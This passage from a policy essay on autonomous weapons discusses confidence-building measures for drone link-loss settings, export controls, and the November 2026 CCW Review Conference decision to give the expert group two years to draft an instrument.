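An unverified treaty would probably help most with careless design. A government that has to ask what its drone does after link loss may discover that nobody had thought about it, and may choose "return" because the alternative is hard to justify. The treaty would probably do least to restrain an army that has deliberately chosen to have its drones hunt for targets after losing the link.

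### Measures to build confidence

Confidence-building measures fall between an unverified promise and an inspection. They are voluntary steps that make a state's intentions easier to judge without proving that it complies. One example is the exchange of legal-review practices in the December draft.

A common list of fallback settings, with agreed meanings like those in PX4's menu, could be another. If armies adopted the list, a state could declare that its small attack drones never use "search and attack", and other states would know what it had promised. It would not have to reveal its timeouts or where the drones fly when they return, the details an enemy could exploit most easily.

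Such a declaration could be false. The 1994 missile detargeting pledge showed that a statement about stored data reveals little, and that politicians quickly start to treat it as fact. Joint trials would add some evidence, since observers could at least see one drone behave as its owner had declared. A published legal-review checklist with a question about link loss would add less, but it would be easy to produce, and a state without one would stand out once most others had one.

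Exports may be a more practical place to start. Armenia told the group that it would have welcomed text on responsible transfers and on the risk that buyers pass weapons on, and India raised the same risk. An exporter knows the software it sells and can leave out the hunting option or require buyers to ask for it separately. It could also tell other governments that it had done so. This would not limit the exporter's own army, and a skilled buyer might add the option later, but it would cover states that buy drones and can't rewrite the software.

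### The decision of November 2026

The report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, a meeting of all the parties held roughly every five years. Support for negotiations had grown by then. After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. By the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

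Under the consensus rule, a majority was not enough. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and repeated that existing law was sufficient. On Saturday 21 November the parties settled for giving the GGE two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. They will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

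Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. Both views are defensible. The group has moved from discussing elements to drafting an instrument, which several governments had resisted for years, but Russia and the United States have not conceded anything on the question that matters most to them.

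The undecided legal form makes it harder to draft any rule on checking. Governments are unlikely to work out how inspectors would enter a depot if the text may turn out to be voluntary. Those that want a binding protocol may also leave inspections out to avoid giving its opponents another reason to refuse. But a technical rule on link loss could go into either kind of text, and engineers could start on the details before the form is decided. The group begins drafting in 2027, and any single party will be able to block such a rule.
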